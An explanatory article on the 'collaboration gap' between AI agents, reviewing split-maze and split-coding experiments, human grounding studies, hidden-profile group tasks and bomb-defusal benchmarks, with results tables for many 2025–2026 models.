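# Split mazes and split coding tasks as tests of collaboration between AI agents, and why agents fail to coordinate

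## Why collaboration between AI agents is tested with split maps and split code

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps, sending messages, editing files or running commands and continuing after it sees each result. Developers now often put several agents on one job, and those agents may differ in what they know, which tools they have and who built them. An agent that does a job very well alone can still work poorly with others, so researchers have started to test the two abilities separately.

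Two kinds of test are common. In one, two agents have to find a route through a maze, and each has a copy of the map with about half the cells hidden. In the other, two agents work on the same program, and each has to add a different feature. They can both read the whole program, but neither can read the other's assignment. Both tests create partial observability, meaning that each agent sees only part of the information the task depends on. Together the two agents have everything they need, but they have to talk to combine it.

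Researchers want to measure the collaboration gap, which is the drop from the solo baseline (one agent's result doing the whole job alone) to a team's result on the same job. If one agent solves 80 mazes out of 100 and a pair solves 50, the gap is 30 percentage points, or a bit more than a third of the solo baseline. Papers report the gap both ways, so it helps to check which one a figure uses. Two papers focus on this gap. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, November 2025) measured it with mazes, and *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) measured it with code, calling it the "coordination gap" and the "curse of coordination". Both found that models that do a job well alone usually do it worse in pairs.

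### A job that one agent could do alone

Testing collaboration on a maze that one agent can solve alone helps to show why a team fails. If the agent finds the route alone but two copies of it get lost together, poor maze-solving is an unlikely explanation. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) gives an example of a task that does need a team, pushing a box too heavy for any single robot. If two robots fail to move the box, the cause could be weak motors or pushing at different moments, and there is no solo run to help tell which.

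The pair differs from the lone agent both in having a partner and in having its map split in two, and combining the halves takes work even for an agent that holds both. Davidson and colleagues therefore ran a further condition in which a single agent gets both halves. Any drop in its performance compared with having the whole map shows the effect of splitting the information, and any further drop for a pair shows the effect of having to work through another agent. This comparison is only as accurate as the match between the conditions. A pair that must agree on every move within a limited number of turns has a slightly different task from an agent that can simply write down a route.

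The two agents also share a goal. Researchers have tested language models in negotiations too, but Davidson and colleagues note that each side in a negotiation often has a reason to withhold information or deceive. In a shared maze, neither agent gains anything by hiding a wall, so when the pair fails, the cause must be how the agents communicate and reason.

### Grounding

The same maze can be described in many equally correct ways, so partners have to settle on one. Psychologists call this grounding, the process by which partners make sure they mean the same thing by the same words, coordinates or names.

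*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) uses a recorded conversation to argue that speaking a sentence isn't enough to communicate it. Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara answers "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and only then does she say no. Contrary to the usual view, Clark and Brennan argue that Alan had uttered a question but hadn't yet asked her anything when he first spoke, because she hadn't understood him. They divide a contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the presentation phase, one partner says something. In the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood it. Without that evidence, the speaker can't tell whether the partner missed the words entirely, noticed them without hearing them properly, heard them without understanding, or understood.

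The absence of complaint is weak evidence of understanding, so people usually look for something better, such as a nod, an "uh huh" or a reply that fits. How much evidence they need depends on the task, because partners try to reach understanding "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". That criterion is strict for telephone numbers, which callers to British directory enquiries repeated back word for word more than 70% of the time. People also take care when identifying objects. In one of Clark and Brennan's examples, an expert helping a novice assemble a pump describes a spout, waits for "okay", and only then explains where the spout goes.

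The medium also affects collaboration. Agents that exchange text are in much the same position as people who write emails. They can reread the whole conversation, but unlike two people at a table, they can't point at a cell or a line of code or see what the other is looking at. They have to describe in words whatever they would otherwise point to.

### How people learn to describe a maze

Davidson and colleagues modelled their test on a much older experiment with people, from Garrod and Anderson's *Saying what you mean in dialogue* (1987). Two players sat in separate rooms, each with a screen showing the same maze of boxes joined by paths. Each player saw only their own position and goal. Gates blocked different paths for each player, and some boxes were switches. If player A stepped on a box marked as a switch on B's screen, all of B's open paths closed and all the closed ones opened. A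 couldn't see B's switches, so when B was stuck behind a gate, B had to find out where A was and guide A to a switch.

The experimenters recorded 56 games played by 29 pairs of Glasgow students, collected 1,396 descriptions of positions, and sorted them into four schemes. The examples below all describe the same box.

| Scheme | How it works | Example | Share of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | A tour along the paths to the box | "See the bottom right, go two along and two up" | 36.8% |
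| Coordinate | A row and a column, or a code such as C4 | "I'm on the third row and fourth column" | 23.4% |
| Line | A line of boxes, then a place on it | "Third column from the right, two from the bottom" | 22.5% |
| Figural | A shape in the maze, then a part of it | The upper left corner of "the rectangle at the bottom right" | 17.3% |

Even the meaning of "row" varied, with some pairs using it only for horizontal lines of boxes and others only for vertical ones. Within a pair, however, the players converged. Garrod and Anderson could compare the first and second games of 20 pairs. Partners shared a main scheme in 10 of those pairs in the first game and in 19 in the second. By chance, fewer than a third of the pairs would have matched.

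Pairs seldom arrived at a shared scheme by explicitly agreeing on one. Garrod and Anderson found explicit negotiation in only 15 games. In nine of these it came after the pair had already finished a whole game, and in the rest after seven descriptions on average. Even then, the negotiated scheme fitted just 59% of the descriptions that followed. Most players seem instead to have worded each description by the same rules they had just used to interpret their partner's last one. Garrod and Anderson call this output/input co-ordination. It takes little effort because nobody has to stop the game to discuss language.

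It also has a flaw, because a player who can make sense of the partner's words assumes that both are using the same scheme, and they may not be. In a five-by-five grid, the centre box is "C 3" whichever corner the players count from. Two players could agree on that box, believe they had understood each other, and then use the next label for different boxes.

People get out of such trouble by noticing it. The book chapter *The Challenge of Dialogue* reprints an exchange from the experiment in which one player gives her position as "two along from the bottom one up". Her partner asks which side, and she tells him, but he still seems to have a different box in mind. She then asks whether their mazes are identical. He starts again from the left edge, one step at a time, and by the end they both have the same box in mind.

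Mills and Healey (2008), in *Semantic negotiation in dialogue*, think that repairs like this one drive convergence. They argue that if players only copied each other, they would keep the first scheme that worked. Instead, over repeated games, players drift from shapes and paths towards lines and coordinates. In the typical progression they describe, "The piece of the maze sticking out" has become "6,1" after 45 minutes. When an abstract description fails, players often go back to something they can both pick out by eye, such as "the last square", and try the abstract scheme again later. Mills and Healey also cite a 1994 experiment by Garrod and Doherty that copying alone can't easily explain, in which players who kept changing partners within a small group started out less coordinated than fixed pairs but ended up more coordinated.

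We can't tell from this whether people also have a collaboration gap. The human game needs two players, so it has no solo baseline, and the experimenters studied how people talk rather than how often they win. The version for AI agents replaces the gates and switches with hidden map cells, which makes a solo comparison possible.

### Two programmers and one code base

Software teams have a similar problem. Programmers keep a program's files and the history of changes to them in a repository. When two programmers work at the same time, each edits a separate copy and produces a patch, a list of lines to add and remove. Somebody then has to merge the patches by applying both to the original files.

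Version-control software does most of this automatically, by comparing lines. Git's documentation sets out the rule for the most widely used program of this type. Where one side changed an area of a file and the other left it alone, the merged file simply takes the change. Where both sides changed the same area, Git has no basis for choosing, so it leaves both versions in the file for a person to sort out. This is a merge conflict: two sets of edits to the same lines that version-control software cannot combine by itself. (Edits to directly neighbouring lines can set one off as well.)

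The rule concerns the position of the edits and ignores their meaning. *Evaluation of Version Control Merge Tools* (2024) has a neat illustration. A program contains a function, a named piece of code, with the name `mult`. One programmer renames it `multiply`. The other, further down the file, adds a line that uses it under the old name. After the merge, the two edited lines might look like this:

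```
def multiply(a, b): return a * b
total = mult(price, quantity)
```

Other lines separate these two in the file, so Git merges them without a warning. The program then fails at the second line because nothing in it is named `mult` anymore. According to *Detecting Semantic Conflicts using Static Analysis* (2023), incompatible edits can get past this kind of merge tool if even one line separates them. Git also reports conflicts between compatible edits, such as when one programmer renames a variable and the other changes its value on the same line.

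A clean merge is therefore poor evidence that two programmers coordinated, and a merge conflict doesn't prove that they failed to. Someone has to run the combined program to find out whether it works, so programmers write tests, which are short pieces of code that call a part of the program and check the result. Da Silva, Borba and colleagues, in *Detecting semantic conflicts with unit tests*, use tests because spotting such clashes requires understanding what the software does, which merge tools can't do. Khatua and colleagues likewise merge the two agents' patches and then run the tests for both features. The pair scores only if every test passes, which is called joint success.

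An agent that adds both features alone has an easier time because it knows that it renamed `mult` and has no second patch to merge. In a pair, one agent has to think to mention the new name, and the other has to act on the message.

### Partners without a shared plan

Settling things in advance could prevent much of this. A central planner, which may be a program or another agent, can divide the job so that no two agents edit the same lines of code. A fixed message format can require every position to be written as a row followed by a column. Teams of robots have traditionally worked this way. In the slides for their 2010 paper, Stone and colleagues compare it to a "locker room agreement", the plan a sports team makes before a game.

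Their own subject is ad hoc teamwork, which means working with a partner one has never trained or planned with. Their example is a cyclist who has a bad fall in a park in a foreign country. Several strangers run to help. They all want the same thing, but nobody knows who has a phone or who is trained in first aid, and some don't share a language. A good helper quickly works out what the others know and can do, picks a role to match, and adjusts if a doctor arrives.

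Stone and colleagues also proposed a way to score this skill. An evaluator replaces a random member of a team that can do the task with the candidate and records the result. The evaluator repeats this for two candidates over many tasks and teams, and the one with the higher total is the better ad hoc player. This procedure rates an individual across many partners, whereas the collaboration gap compares a particular team with a lone worker. An agent could do well on one measure and badly on the other, for instance if it works well with copies of itself but poorly with anyone else.

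Davidson and colleagues give two reasons why planners and fixed formats won't be enough for AI agents. Nobody can write a protocol in advance for every situation agents will meet, or enforce one on agents that belong to different owners. Both points are fair, but they apply mainly to agents from different organisations. A company that runs all of its own agents can impose whatever plan and format it likes, so a test of unguided conversation may well be too pessimistic about how its agents would perform. Davidson and colleagues would answer that imposing structure doesn't solve the whole problem. They cite a 2025 study by Pan and others, which listed poor communication and conflicting behaviour among the failures of popular multi-agent systems.

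By Stone's standard, two copies of one model are an easy case of ad hoc teamwork, because they speak the same language and have the same habits. But the Glasgow students also had more or less the same language and habits, and they still had to find out what their partners meant by "row".

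## Experiments with two agents who each see half a maze

Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models from ten developers on mazes, both alone and in pairs. A later version of their paper appeared at COLM 2026, a conference on language models, but all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

### How a game works

A maze is a square grid of open cells and walls, with a start and a goal. In the main experiment the grid is 6×6, about 30% of the cells are walls, and the average solution is seven to nine steps long. Davidson and colleagues chose these settings because most models can solve such a maze alone.

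For each game, a program chooses at random which cells to hide in each agent's copy of the maze. These two copies are the split maps. The paper has a small 5×5 example, in which @ is the start, * the goal, a dot an open cell, # a wall and ? a hidden cell. The whole maze is on the right:

```
Agent A     Agent B     Whole maze
@.???       @?...       @....
.?..?       ?.??#       ....#
#???.       ?#..?       ##...
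?...?       #???.       #....
.??#*       ?##?*       .###*
```

One of the shortest routes takes eight steps: two right, two down, two right and two down. Neither agent could plan it alone. B can't tell whether any first step is safe, because both cells next to the start are hidden on its map. A can see that both are open, but it can't see an open cell beyond either of them. Of the seven cells between the start and the goal on this route, A sees three and B sees four.

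Each agent receives its own map, the legend and the rules. Agents move one cell at a time, up, down, left or right, and a move takes effect as soon as both have agreed to it. Stepping into a wall ends the game. When the agents think they have reached the goal, they must write "ACTI!". They get no other instructions on how to talk or how to name a cell. The conversation stops after 50 turns, which leaves plenty of room because an agent can accept one move and propose the next in the same message. An eight-step route therefore needs only nine messages.

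Developers train chat models to answer a user, and the models tend to agree with users too readily, which is a problem when two of them talk to each other. Each agent is therefore told in its instructions that the user is only passing on messages from another agent, and every message from the partner has a label.

Two copies of GPT-5, an OpenAI model, started one of the 6×6 games well. In two messages they settled on a way of naming cells, agreed on a first move and shared a good part of the map. The first agent said it would write "r1c1" for row 1, column 1, counting from the top left, and gave the positions of the start and the goal. Its map hid both neighbours of the start, so it asked about them. It suggested moving right if possible, because it could see an open cell one step further along. The second agent replied that the cell on the right was open and the one below was a wall. It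 agreed to move right, listed eleven more cells from its own map and asked about five others.

Free conversation like this is hard to score automatically, because every pair may describe its route differently. Davidson and colleagues use another model, GPT-4.1, to read the transcript and write down the moves the agents agreed on and the notation they seem to have used. A program then checks the route against the real maze under many possible schemes. The agents may have counted from 0 or from 1, started at any of the four corners, and put either the row or the column first, and these choices alone give 16 readings of a pair of numbers. The program scores the pair on the most favourable reading. This is meant to keep an unusual notation from hurting the score as long as both agents stick to it. However, the program had no rule for the "r1c2" notation in the GPT-5 game above, so it marked that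 game as a failure. When Davidson and colleagues had other models regrade a sample of games, the averages barely changed.

### Alone with one map, alone with two, and in a pair

Each model plays about 100 games in each of three conditions: a lone agent with the full map, a lone agent with both split maps, and two copies of the model (an "identical pair") with one split map each.

If a lone agent does worse with two split maps than with one complete map, the drop measures how much performance is lost in combining them. If a pair of agents does worse still, the further drop is due to working through a partner.

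Working alone with the full map, half the models solved nearly every maze, and most of the rest got at least part of the way. About a third did significantly worse when given the map as two separate halves. When two agents each held one half, nearly every model had a statistically reliable drop. Most models, then, had little trouble combining the halves alone but did worse when a second agent held one of them.

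The two tasks aren't perfectly matched, though, because a lone agent gets a prompt to review its whole route before its answer counts, while a pair can't take back a move that both have agreed to. The rules allow the two agents to exchange complete maps and plan the whole route before they move, in which case being unable to undo a move matters little. The better models tend to do this. Many of the smaller ones work out the route one cell at a time, so some of the gap between their solo and paired results may come from being unable to undo moves. A lone agent that had to commit to one move at a time would make a closer comparison.

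Running out of context or turns is a less likely explanation for the failures. Games typically ended within 20 to 40 messages, and the median message was under 100 tokens (very roughly 75 words), which makes for a short conversation for any of these models. Failed games rarely reached the 50-turn limit.

### Partial credit and complete routes

Davidson and colleagues score games in two ways. Full success is the share of games in which the agents follow a valid route all the way to the goal. The other score, which they call the weighted outcome, gives partial credit. Let *a* be the length of the shortest route from the start to the goal, and *b* the distance that remains from the last valid position the agents reached. Then

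weighted outcome = (*a* − *b*) / *a*

In a maze whose shortest route is 8 steps, a pair that ends 2 steps from the goal scores (8 − 2) / 8 = 0.75, and a pair that never moves scores 0. A pair that ends in a dead end 10 steps from the goal scores (8 − 10) / 8 = −0.25. Detours don't lower the score as long as the pair reaches the goal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 visited almost every open cell of one maze on its way to the goal and used all 50 turns.

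A low positive score can also come from very little collaboration. Both agents can see where the goal is, so they could head straight for it without checking either map. With 30% walls, they would take a bit more than two safe steps on average before hitting a wall. On an eight-step route, that is worth about a quarter of the score, provided none of those steps led into a dead end. This rough calculation suggests that a weighted outcome of 0.3 or 0.4 doesn't show much teamwork.

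The table gives both scores for 15 of the models, each paired with a copy of itself. The third column shows whether a model is distilled, meaning that its developer trained it on the output of a larger model. Davidson and colleagues inferred this from public information and weren't always sure.

| Model | Developer | Distilled | Weighted outcome | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | no | 0.99 | 0.97 |
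| Grok 4 | xAI | no | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Grok 3 mini | xAI | probably not | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| o3 | OpenAI | no | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 mini | OpenAI | yes | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | no | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | no | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | yes | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | no | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | no | 0.48 | 0.23 |
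| Grok 3 | xAI | no | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Anthropic | probably not | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | OpenAI | yes | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5 nano | OpenAI | yes | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Google | yes | 0.36 | 0.04 |

The margins of error are at most 0.06 for the weighted outcome and 0.09 for full success.

GPT-5, the best model in the test and one of the best of 2025, had almost no collaboration gap at this size. Its pairs solved 97% of the mazes, and Davidson and colleagues attributed the failures to the scoring program's trouble with GPT-5's notation. So the paper's main finding, that models that do well alone do worse in pairs, already had one exception in practice when the paper appeared.

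Further down the table, the gap between solo and paired performance depends heavily on the score used. GPT-4.1 mini can solve these mazes alone. Its pairs covered 39% of the distance on average (the weighted outcome) but finished only one maze in a hundred (full success). If a model solved every maze alone and got these results in pairs, the gap would be 61 percentage points by weighted outcome and 99 by full success. The score also affects comparisons between models, since o3's pairs did a little over twice as well as GPT-4.1 mini's by weighted outcome and 66 times as well by full success.

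The two scores together also suggest where games went wrong. A solved maze scores 1, so the 66% of games that o3's pairs solved contribute 0.66 to their average of 0.88. The remaining 0.22 comes from the 34% they failed, or about 0.65 per failed game. The same calculation for Gemini 2.5 Pro gives about 0.38. When o3's pairs failed, they had usually covered most of the distance, whereas Gemini's pairs tended to fail earlier. That's why o3 is ahead on the weighted outcome and behind on full success, though the margins of error overlap on both.

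Davidson and colleagues mostly report the weighted outcome because it gives a continuous signal. This makes sense for studying what helps a weak pair, since a full success rate of 1% would hide modest improvements. Full success is usually more relevant for judging whether a team can do a job, because an incomplete route is of little use to someone who needs to reach the end.

### Mixed pairs and the opening message

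Agents from different owners will often run on different models, so Davidson and colleagues also tested pairs of two different models. They ran at least 50 games for each pairing.

A mixed pair usually scores no higher than two copies of its stronger model. Two copies of o3 score 0.88 and two copies of GPT-4.1 mini score 0.39, while o3 with GPT-4.1 mini reaches 0.77 at best. GPT-5 scores 0.99 with a copy of itself but at most 0.82 with GPT-5 nano. Davidson and colleagues find these lower scores surprising because the stronger agent can refuse any bad move. It can't see half of the cells, though, so if its partner misreports one of them, it has no map of its own to check the report against and may not know that a move is bad.

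Which model speaks first also affects the results. In each pairing, the model named first opens the conversation, and everything else stays the same. The table shows some of the larger differences and two pairings that don't fit the pattern.

| Stronger model | Weaker model | Stronger opens: weighted outcome (full success) | Weaker opens: weighted outcome (full success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.77 (0.52) | 0.62 (0.31) |
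| Grok 3 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.74 (0.63) | 0.42 (0.18) |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 nano | 0.65 (0.33) | 0.45 (0.19) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.86 (0.75) | 0.68 (0.54) |
| o3 | GPT-4.1 | 0.76 (0.48) | 0.76 (0.48) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 (0.70) | 0.85 (0.78) |

The paper gives results in both orders for 33 mixed pairs. In 25 of them, the weighted outcome was higher when the stronger model (the one that did better with a copy of itself) went first. It was lower in six and equal in two. That is far from an even split, but it isn't a proper significance test, because many of the individual differences are smaller than their margins of error and the same few models appear in many of the pairs.

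It is reasonable to think that the opening message itself makes the difference, because swapping the order changes neither the two models, nor their maze-solving ability, nor the information they hold. For o3 and GPT-4.1 mini, the swap moves full success from 31% to 52%. Davidson and colleagues connect this to a habit of copying the format of the first message. They also found that two weaker agents did better when o3 wrote the opening message and they finished the game by themselves.

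Pairing two different models can lower or raise their scores compared with pairing each with a copy of itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini score 0.36 and 0.39 with copies of themselves but only about 0.3 together, whichever goes first. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 0.48 with a copy of itself and 0.86 with Gemini 2.5 Flash going first. That is also higher than the 0.76 Flash scores with its own copy, although the margins of error just about meet. Sonnet's improvement is partly explained by how its identical pairs behaved. In some, the agents got stuck asking each other to confirm a move they had already made. In others, they explored separately, which the instructions didn't clearly forbid but the scoring program counted as a failure. The score of 0.48 therefore probably understates how well two copies of Sonnet can work together.

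Davidson and colleagues also suggest that models may collaborate better with others from the same developer. Flash-Lite gained nothing from working with GPT-4.1, but reached 0.71 when Gemini 2.5 Flash went first. This is weak evidence because Flash is a much better player than GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also from the same family, is stronger still but scored only 0.54 to 0.58 with Flash-Lite. Pro tends to write short messages, which seem to give another copy of Pro enough information but a weaker partner too little.

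### Larger mazes and more walls

GPT-5 had nearly reached the maximum score on 6×6 mazes. To make the task harder, Davidson and colleagues gave lone agents mazes from 4×4 up to 18×18. When given both split maps, most models did far worse on mazes larger than 6×6. GPT-5 and o3 still did very well on mazes up to 12×12, and GPT-5 solved the 12×12 mazes perfectly with either kind of map.

They then paired each of five strong models with a copy of itself on 8×8 and 10×10 mazes. Results fell considerably for o3, Grok 3 mini, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but barely for GPT-5.

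The results for o3 are the most informative because it could still combine the two maps well alone at 10×10, so most of what its pairs lost at that size must come from working with a partner. When a model struggles to combine large maps alone, a poor result in a pair could simply reflect that. The collaboration gap for o3 grew with the maze. This fits with the demands of the task, since a 10×10 maze has nearly three times as many cells to describe as a 6×6 maze, and the agents can make a mistake in each description.

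Davidson and colleagues tested the effect of wall density on three OpenAI models working alone on 6×6 mazes, with about 30 games at each of six densities from no walls to 75%. When given both split maps, all three models did worse as wall density increased. When given the full map, GPT-4.1 nano declined steadily, while the results for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini varied most at densities between 30% and 45%. The main experiment used 30%, the low end of that range, so a slightly different density could have changed these models' solo baselines. No pairs were tested, so these runs don't show whether extra walls widen the collaboration gap.

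### Smaller and distilled models

Within a model family, smaller models solve fewer mazes when paired with copies of themselves. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano solve 97%, 67% and 5% of the mazes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite solve 74%, 64% and 4%. Davidson and colleagues think distillation may be partly responsible, because a small model trained on a larger one's answers might learn how to solve problems but not how to work with others.

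Distillation may hurt collaboration, but these results can't separate its effect from that of size, because the distilled models are also the small ones. The best evidence for a separate effect is Grok 3 mini, which xAI reportedly built as a small model instead of distilling it from a larger one. Its pairs solve 82% of the mazes, against 13% for the full Grok 3. However, Davidson and colleagues also found that models that "think" before answering tend to do better, which could explain this result just as well. Some distilled models also collaborate well. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both beat GPT-4.1, which isn't distilled, by a wide margin. Settling the question would require training two models of the same size, one with distillation and one without, and comparing how much worse each does in a pair than alone.

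The cause may not matter much to someone choosing models. Small models are attractive for teams of many agents because they are cheap, but in this test, several that could solve mazes alone hardly ever solved them together.

### A similar test with models from 2026

*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a rerun on newer models. It uses GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini alongside the older GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 mini, again on 6×6 mazes with 30% walls. It mainly tests whether agents do better by exchanging probabilities, but it also includes trials in which two copies of GPT-5.4-nano, or two copies of GPT-4.1 mini, could send each other unrestricted messages.

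GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the mazes when it worked alone with the full map, but almost none when it worked in a pair. Pairs of GPT-4.1 mini also solved almost none, in line with the 1% that Davidson and colleagues had found.

Much of this could come from the rules, though, which are harsher than in the original. Each maze has only one correct route, and a single step off it ends the game, so a pair can't back out of a dead end. The start and goal are in opposite corners, so the route takes at least ten steps. Even a pair that chose correctly 75% of the time would finish only about 6% of ten-step mazes (0.75^10). The score counts only finished mazes, so it doesn't show how far the agents got in the others.

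The conversation works differently too. For each move the agents exchange four messages, and whoever sends the last one decides. Each agent sees its own map, the moves so far and its partner's latest message, but nothing earlier in the conversation. In the original test, an agent could describe its whole map in the first message and its partner could reread it later. Here the partner can no longer see that description once a newer message arrives, unless somebody repeats it. The experiment also never gives a lone agent both split maps, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from having to combine them.

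The experiment shows that a small model from 2026 can still be good at mazes alone and nearly useless in a pair, at least when the pair has little memory and no room for error. It doesn't show how the largest models of 2026 would do, because Shi and colleagues tested only the nano and mini versions of GPT-5.4, and allowed unrestricted messages only for the nano version. The larger models could improve only slightly on GPT-5's score on the original 6×6 test, which was already close to perfect. Testing them with bigger mazes and weaker partners, where even GPT-5 lost points, would tell us more.

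## Experiments with other tasks that divide information between agents

The collaboration gap could be specific to mazes, where one misreported wall can end the game. Researchers have also divided information between agents in group decisions, bomb-defusal games, menu planning and picture matching. Some of these studies don't report a solo baseline in their main results, which makes a low team score hard to interpret.

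### Groups that don't know their facts differ

In a split map, question marks show each agent what it is missing. Psychologists study a harder situation called a hidden profile. Everyone in a group knows certain facts, and each member also knows one that the others don't, but nobody knows which facts are shared and which are private. The shared facts point to a wrong answer. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks of this kind for AI agents.

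In one task, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. A bridge leads to West City, a tunnel to East Town, and a driveway and walking trails to North Hill. All four know that the two towns have beds ready and that a mudslide blocks the trails, so North Hill looks like the worst choice. But one leader knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire has stopped it. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

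Across 15 models, single agents with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time. Groups with the facts divided among their members chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, no better than picking one of three options at random. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67% in groups and 98% alone.

Lack of skill can't explain much of the 50-point gap. GPT-4.1 wrote most of the tasks, and Li and colleagues kept only those it usually solved with all the facts and usually failed with only one agent's share. But this selection also makes the tasks more misleading than an ordinary meeting, so the gap is probably larger than most teams would see.

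People also have a collaboration gap on these tasks, which the Glasgow maze game couldn't show. On three of the tasks, 12.5% of participants in groups of four chose correctly before a 15-minute chat and 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% of people who had all the facts from the start. GPT-4.1 went from 1% to 23% on the same tasks, compared with 73% when it had all the facts. These results fit a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod. As *Consilience* (2026) summarises it, human groups talked much more about facts they all had than about facts only one member had, and they found the right answer less often than groups with full information.

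To find out why the agents failed, Li and colleagues had each agent disclose everything it knew in its first message. On 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's score from 4% to 93% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17% to 98%. Flash had averaged 55% on the full set, so its 17% is oddly low for a mostly random sample, but 98% is far above either figure. A team can fail because its messages hold too little, because agents choose the wrong facts to send, or because partners don't use what they receive. In HiddenBench, the problem was clearly in what agents sent. Merely asking them to disclose their information worked less well. GPT-4.1's groups reached 37% when the prompt mentioned that their information differed and 47% when they were told to share everything.

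### Bombs with the manual out of sight

In the video game *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*, one player sees a bomb covered in small puzzles and the other has the manual for solving them. *COMMA* (Ossowski, Maqbool and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark based on this idea, with ten kinds of puzzle and mostly rewritten manuals. The best AI pair, two copies of OpenAI's o4-mini, earned 54% in partial credit, while random actions earned 19%. Human solvers earned 69% with GPT-4o reading the manual, but those humans were the researchers. The main results don't include a single agent given both the picture of the puzzle and the manual, so they don't show how much of the failure came from weak communication rather than weak puzzle-solving.

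In *GPTNT*, Parekh, McCallum and colleagues (2026) tested five models in the real game, with the bomb's clock running while they wrote. No pair of agents defused any of the ten bombs, which had three or four puzzles each. All five models together solved 15 puzzles, fewer than the 18 solved by the worst of ten human pairs. The human pairs, who talked aloud, defused 2.8 bombs on average, and the best pair defused six. Speed was only part of the models' problem, because when the researchers froze the clock during each agent's turn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 defused only one bomb each and the other models still defused none.

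The researchers then tried bombs with a single puzzle, again with the clock frozen. They removed first the partner and then the manual. The table shows the percentage of 110 bombs defused.

| Model | Identical pair | Alone with the manual | Alone without the manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.1 | 40.0 | 26.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.2 | 34.5 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.9 | 12.7 | 11.8 |
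| InternVL 3.5 | 12.7 | 13.6 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3.5 | 10.9 | 24.5 | 11.8 |
| Average | 24.4 | 25.1 | 16.9 |

Parekh and colleagues conclude that communication is a source of error, because lone agents beat the average over all pairings, which is 20.9%. But that average includes pairs of a strong model and a weak one. When both agents were the same model, there was almost no collaboration gap, and only Qwen3.5 did clearly better alone. Lone agents were also bad at these puzzles. In separate quizzes about pictures of the bomb, the models answered fewer than half of the counting questions correctly. The researchers had also turned off extended reasoning because it used up too much of the time limit. The failure to defuse any full bomb is therefore weak evidence about collaboration, especially as nobody tested a lone agent on those ten bombs.

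The last column shows how much the models had learned about the game in training. GPT-5.2 defused all ten bombs of the simplest wire puzzle without a partner or a manual. Lone agents without a manual defused 17% of bombs on average, compared with 3% for random actions. A pair's success therefore doesn't prove that either agent gave the other useful information.

Identical pairs and lone agents had similar averages, but which did better depended on the puzzle. On the simple wire puzzle, pairs succeeded 48% of the time and lone agents 70%. On a puzzle that requires remembering earlier steps, pairs succeeded 44% of the time and lone agents 24%. The pairs probably did better there because their messages gave them a written record of those steps.

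Grounding was also a problem here. Gemini and GPT-5.2 called one of the keypad symbols a "smiley face", while Qwen3.5 called it a "magnet". Two copies of one model may avoid that mismatch, but they can still misunderstand a description that fits several parts of the bomb. In the quizzes, the models noticed that a question about the picture was ambiguous only 7% of the time. An agent that doesn't notice the ambiguity has no reason to ask about it, so it can't make the kind of repair the Glasgow players made.

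### An answer that has to pass through a third agent

*Sanzaru* (Li, An and Du, 2026) divides a bomb puzzle between three agents that also differ in how they can communicate. Deaf sees the bomb and can speak but can't hear. Mute has the manual but can only gesture, using 42 hand emoji with no agreed meanings. Blind holds the wire cutters and can hear and speak but can't see.

Suppose the light is green and the rule in the manual is to cut the red wire when the light is green. Deaf reports the light's color and the positions of the wires. Mute hears this and looks up the answer, but Blind can't see gestures, so Mute has to sign to Deaf. Deaf has to work out what the signs mean and tell Blind to cut wire 3. One wrong cut or running out of rounds ends the game.

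Teams made up of three copies of the same model won 49% of 1,512 games. Across the seven models tested, win rates ranged from 20% for Qwen-3.8-Flash to 86% for Gemini-3.8-Flash. The ranking is weak evidence about the models themselves, because Li and colleagues turned off thinking for three of them to save money. Uncapped thinking raised Qwen's win rate from 20% to 60%.

They tested a lone agent with all the information for only one model, GPT-5.6-Luna. It solved 90% of the puzzles alone and 41% as a team. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a model from 2026 can still do much worse in a team than alone, but part of the gap comes from having to invent a sign language, which a lone agent doesn't need. The gap might be smaller for agents that can write to each other freely. Gemini-3.8-Flash wasn't tested alone, but since its teams won 86% of their games, its gap can't be more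 than 14 points.

Luna's gap between solo and team scores depended on the puzzle. When the light changed colour every round, the lone agent won every game and the team won 11%. By the time an answer had passed from Mute to Deaf to Blind, the light had often changed again, so the team had to work out the answer for a later round. On the easier puzzles where a light flashed a sequence only once, the lone agent and the team both won 44%. The early flashes dropped out of the conversation history before the agents needed them, so a lone agent lost count too. Without the solo runs, both low team scores would have looked like coordination failures.

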